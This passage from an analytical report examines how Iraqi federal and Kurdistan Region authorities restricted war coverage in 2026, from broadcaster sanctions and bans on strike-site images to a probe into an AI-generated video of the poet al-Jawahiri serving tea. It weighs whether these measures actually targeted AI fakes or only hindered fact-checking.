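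Shafaq News' account of the complaint includes no reply from the CMC, but the CMC had explained elsewhere why it thought it could act. It said it was protecting public order within its mandate and threatened violators with legal action under Order 65. Its 2025 regulations cite Section 3 of the order as authority to regulate "all users of telecommunications services", which could include someone posting on Facebook. When it warned the two channels, the CMC also said that publishing the coordinates of sensitive sites or footage of troop movements could give hostile actors "information that endangers lives".

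None of this answers the association's second argument, because a regulator can have authority over a person without being free to invent the penalty. Security is a sound reason to stop a broadcaster from showing a moving convoy, but it has little to do with a Jordanian researcher's remarks on a talk show, for which the CMC imposed a three-month ban on 6 March. On the published evidence, the association has the stronger legal argument, though neither side cites a court ruling on it.

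Despite the complaint, the CMC banned another analyst for 45 days a week later and warned Al-Rasheed TV over the same programme, according to Shafaq News' *Iraq media watchdog sanctions analyst and television program* (2026).

### Denials and a ban on pictures of strikes

Baghdad's Interior Ministry responded to false reports more directly. Shafaq News' *Iraq denies US raid on Baghdad Airport unit* (2026) reports that on 19 March the ministry denied that American forces had raided a police unit at Baghdad airport and confiscated the men's phones. It also warned that spreading misleading information was illegal. Three days later, the ministry denied that anyone had bombed the headquarters of the Defense Industries Commission, which oversees Iraqi arms production. Kurdistan24's *Iraq Denies Reports of Strike on Defense Industries Commission HQ in Baghdad* (2026) quotes that statement in full.

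Both denials were quick and specific, as people hearing a rumour need them to be. Neither mentioned AI or any picture, or included evidence that an outsider could check. The ministry simply asked people to rely on official sources.

The ministry had also made independent checking harder. On 18 March, it banned the publication of photographs and videos from strike sites and told people to stay away from them. Shafaq News' *Iraq bans sharing images of strike sites, warns media and public* (2026) reports that the ministry's cybercrime directorate would work with the courts to pursue violators. Two nights earlier, according to CPJ, the ministry's forces had stopped an Al-Arabiya Al-Hadath correspondent from broadcasting live in the Green Zone while air defences were intercepting a drone near the US embassy.

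### Overlapping orders in the Kurdistan Region

The Kurdistan Region's authorities restricted war coverage earlier and in more detail:

- **7–8 March:** The regional government's Department of Media and Information told news outlets and social media users not to publish pictures that showed the paths of drones or missiles, or where they landed. Shafaq News' *Iraqi Kurdistan restricts publication of drone and missile strike locations* (2026) says that the order also covered casualty figures and the locations of damage.
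- **12 March:** The department reminded the public that it strictly prohibited posting footage of attacks, according to PUKMEDIA's *KRG Urges Public and Media Not to Share Footage* (2026).
- **13 March:** The Region's Security Council instructed the Counter-Terrorism Directorate to act against outlets that harmed security by publishing confidential information or through "unprofessional coverage", as Kurdistan24's *Kurdistan Region Security Council Warns Media Outlets Against Publishing Sensitive Information* reports. Officials who disclosed sensitive information would also face legal action.
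- **15 March:** The authorities suspended Al Jazeera's work in the Region for two weeks.
- **18 March:** The department banned pictures of intercepted drones and their wreckage, and threatened to close outlets permanently, according to Shafaq News' *Kurdistan Region restricts war-related media coverage amid security tensions* (2026).
- **24 March:** The Peshmerga Ministry closed its bases to journalists and forbade its fighters to talk to the media, as Shafaq News' *Peshmerga Ministry restricts media access after Soran deadly attack* (2026) reports. Missiles had killed six Peshmerga that day.

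Under the order suspending Al Jazeera, which CPJ saw, the channel could lose its licence if violations continued. *Kurdistan Region Suspends Al Jazeera Operations for Two Weeks Over War Coverage* (Peregraf, 2026) reports, citing an informed source, that the authorities also revoked one reporter's work permit. The stated reason was a breach of the media guidelines. Neither CPJ nor Peregraf identifies the broadcast that caused the suspension or suggests that the channel had shown anything fabricated.

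Journalists had trouble knowing whom to obey. Omer (2026), in *Press in Crossfire*, an article for the news site KirkukNow, found that the media department, the Culture Ministry, the Peshmerga Ministry, the security police (Asayish) and the journalists' union had all issued instructions. Saman Fawzi, a media law expert, told Omer that under the Region's 2007 press law, the security agencies could complain to a prosecutor but could not punish outlets themselves. Diyari Mohammed, director of the media watchdog Metro Center, said no legal provision allowed the authorities to close an outlet. The clause of the press law that Omer cites protects newspapers from being banned or seized, so whether it also protects a television channel is open to dispute.

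The instructions limited what people could learn about the strikes. Nabaz Rashad, a reporter in Erbil, said that Asayish had warned him to stop working. He also said that residents did not know where drones had come down. Zhilia Ali, who reports from Sulaymaniyah, now names only the city and says that "a certain area" was bombed. A resident who saw a video of an explosion in a particular street could not use such a report to confirm the video or rule it out.

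The rules also stayed in force past the spring. After a later night of drone attacks on Erbil, apparently in July, the Culture Ministry told broadcasters to take information about such incidents only from approved official sources, according to Mohammed's *KRG Mandates Media Adhere to Security Laws and Official Sources During Attacks*.

### The journalists' union in Sulaymaniyah

The Sulaymaniyah branch of the Kurdistan Journalists Syndicate, a professional union, was the only Iraqi body known to have given specific advice about AI fakes during the war. In a statement on 5 April, the branch said hundreds of fakes were circulating daily, but gave no source for the figure. It advised, "If verification is not possible, it is preferable not to publish", Shafaq News reported. It also called for better public education about the media.

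The union's advice was sensible, and more useful to a newsroom than a threat of closure. But the union did not explain how to check a clip, and the Region's other rules hindered the usual methods. An outlet that published an original photograph of a new strike, like the one that exposed the faked enlargement of the fire near Erbil airport, would have risked prosecution under the order of 7–8 March.

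The union itself had prioritized secrecy a month earlier. In a statement quoted in PUKMEDIA's *Amid Missile and Drone attacks, Media Work Becomes Increasingly Challenging* (2026), it asked outlets to be careful with geographic details because some reports could help the attackers and others could "undermine the morale of citizens", a risk that accurate reports can also carry.

### The AI video of a poet serving tea

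The government had reacted quickly to an AI video in February. In the clip, Muhammad Mahdi al-Jawahiri, a revered Iraqi poet who died in 1997, serves tea to Prime Minister al-Sudani. A second scene shows Nuri al-Said, a prime minister under the monarchy, serving Mohammed al-Halbousi, a party leader and former speaker of parliament.

On 18 February, ten days before the war, al-Sudani ordered the CMC to investigate everyone who had made, promoted or distributed an AI-generated video of al-Jawahiri serving him tea. His office called the video "an offense against cultural symbols and state institutions" and an irresponsible use of AI, according to Peregraf's *Al-Sudani Orders Probe Into AI-Generated Video Depicting Al-Jawahiri Serving Him Tea* (2026). Shafaq News' *Iraq probes AI-generated footage deemed "disrespectful"* (2026) reports that he also reserved the right to sue.

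The video's maker was easy to identify because the video was an advertisement. The New Arab's *An AI-generated ad showed Iraqi poet serving tea to politicians* (2026) names the company as Pana Marketing and the writer and director as Ban al-Jumaili. She defended the video as a call for unity between sects and said she had received death threats. She also claimed everyone concerned had approved the details. If that is true, Prime Minister al-Sudani had ordered an inquiry into something his own side had accepted. The political analyst Nathir al-Kandouri thought al-Sudani had probably known about the video and rejected it only after seeing the public anger.

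The CMC had not commented on the scope or timetable of the inquiry when Peregraf published its article, and no outcome is known. Before the war, then, there had been an order to investigate and a threat to sue, but no recorded penalty. The complaint was also about disrespect. False strike videos do harm because people believe them, but few viewers could have believed that a man dead for almost thirty years had poured the prime minister's tea.

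Iraqi officials had some encouragement to police AI content. In October 2025, the non-profit Digital Media Center warned of deepfakes spreading before the elections and praised the Communications and Media Commission's efforts to regulate the internet, according to Rudaw's *AI deepfakes threaten Iraq elections, says digital media NGO* (2025).

### How many measures concerned AI footage

Counting the dated measures described above, from the start of the war to the ceasefire, gives 26:

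| Kind of measure | Number | Known to concern AI-generated footage |
|---|---|---|
| Sanctions on named broadcasters, presenters and commentators | 18 | 0 |
| General restrictions on reporting or filming | 6 | 0 |
| Denials of false reports | 2 | 0 |

The first row combines the CMC's 17 measures with the Kurdistan Region's suspension of Al Jazeera. The table excludes the union's statement because the union is not a state body, and the denial of the Basra pilot story because the "authorities" who issued it may have been American.

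The count probably misses some official action. The press freedom association monitors sanctions on the media, so its list would not include a police summons to a Facebook user or a private request to a platform. The CMC may also have pursued makers of false clips without announcing it. But it publicised its bans on analysts, and a successful case against someone who faked a strike would have been good publicity for a regulator accused of censorship.

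A simpler explanation is that officials acted against the people they could reach. A television channel has a licence and an office in Baghdad, and its guests appear under their own names. Whoever made a false clip of a strike in Nineveh may have been anonymous, abroad or both. The February video also fits, since a company had put its name to it.

The Interior Ministry did address AI misuse later in the year. After the summer announcement about AI-fabricated rumours, it promised strict penalties for people who used AI to make obscene videos (OECD, *Iraqi Ministry Warns Against AI-Generated Obscene Content*, 2026). The CMC's list of prohibited content already includes obscenity but still does not clearly cover false war footage.

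### Whether the restrictions left more room for fakes

The Iraqi outlet 964 argued on 25 March that the Kurdistan Region's bans had only changed where people got their information. In a statement that Omer quotes, it said residents who felt their homes shake were turning to unverified Telegram channels, social media and foreign outlets, and were losing trust in official accounts that came late. Nabil described the war as having remarkably few real images despite the phones and networks available to record it.

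964 was a news outlet under threat of closure, so it had an interest in making this argument. The timing of the known fakes gives the argument limited support. The Basra pilot rumour and both Erbil pictures had appeared by 6 March, before the first formal order in the Region and almost two weeks before Baghdad's ban, although the authorities in Erbil were already discouraging people from filming. Shafaq News published its list of false clips five days after Baghdad's ban, but the list does not date the clips, so it is unclear whether the number had risen.

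The case that the restrictions hindered corrections is stronger, because fact-checkers need genuine images and exact locations. Officials banned both and did not publish a full record of their own.

The bans did have a serious security rationale. An attacker who sees on live television that a missile has landed 300 metres short can correct the next one. Film of an interception can reveal where the air defences are, and the Kurdistan Region's media department feared that wreckage could expose technical and operational data. Peregraf counted more than 300 drones and missiles in the Region in the first two weeks of the war, so a second attack on the same target was a realistic danger. Some journalists agreed, including Shahen Wahab, a Xendan reporter in Sulaymaniyah, who told Omer that outlets filming at attack sites had exposed locations and harmed public security.

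Leaving the address out of a report does not stop an attacker from working out where a strike landed. Misbar located the drone strikes at Victory Base from a wall, a pond and a row of hangars, and an Iranian or militia analyst could do the same with a news photograph that showed similar detail.

An attacker adjusting fire needs footage within minutes, while a fact-checker can still use it the next morning, so a ban on live broadcasts that allowed publication after some hours would have kept most of the protection for military sites. Israel, which had its own reasons for secrecy, banned live views of city skylines during air raid alarms but allowed coverage of civilian damage without precise locations, according to Nabil. The Kurdistan Region's order also covered casualty figures, which don't help anyone aim a drone. None of the published accounts of the Iraqi bans mentions a time after which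 people could show what had happened.
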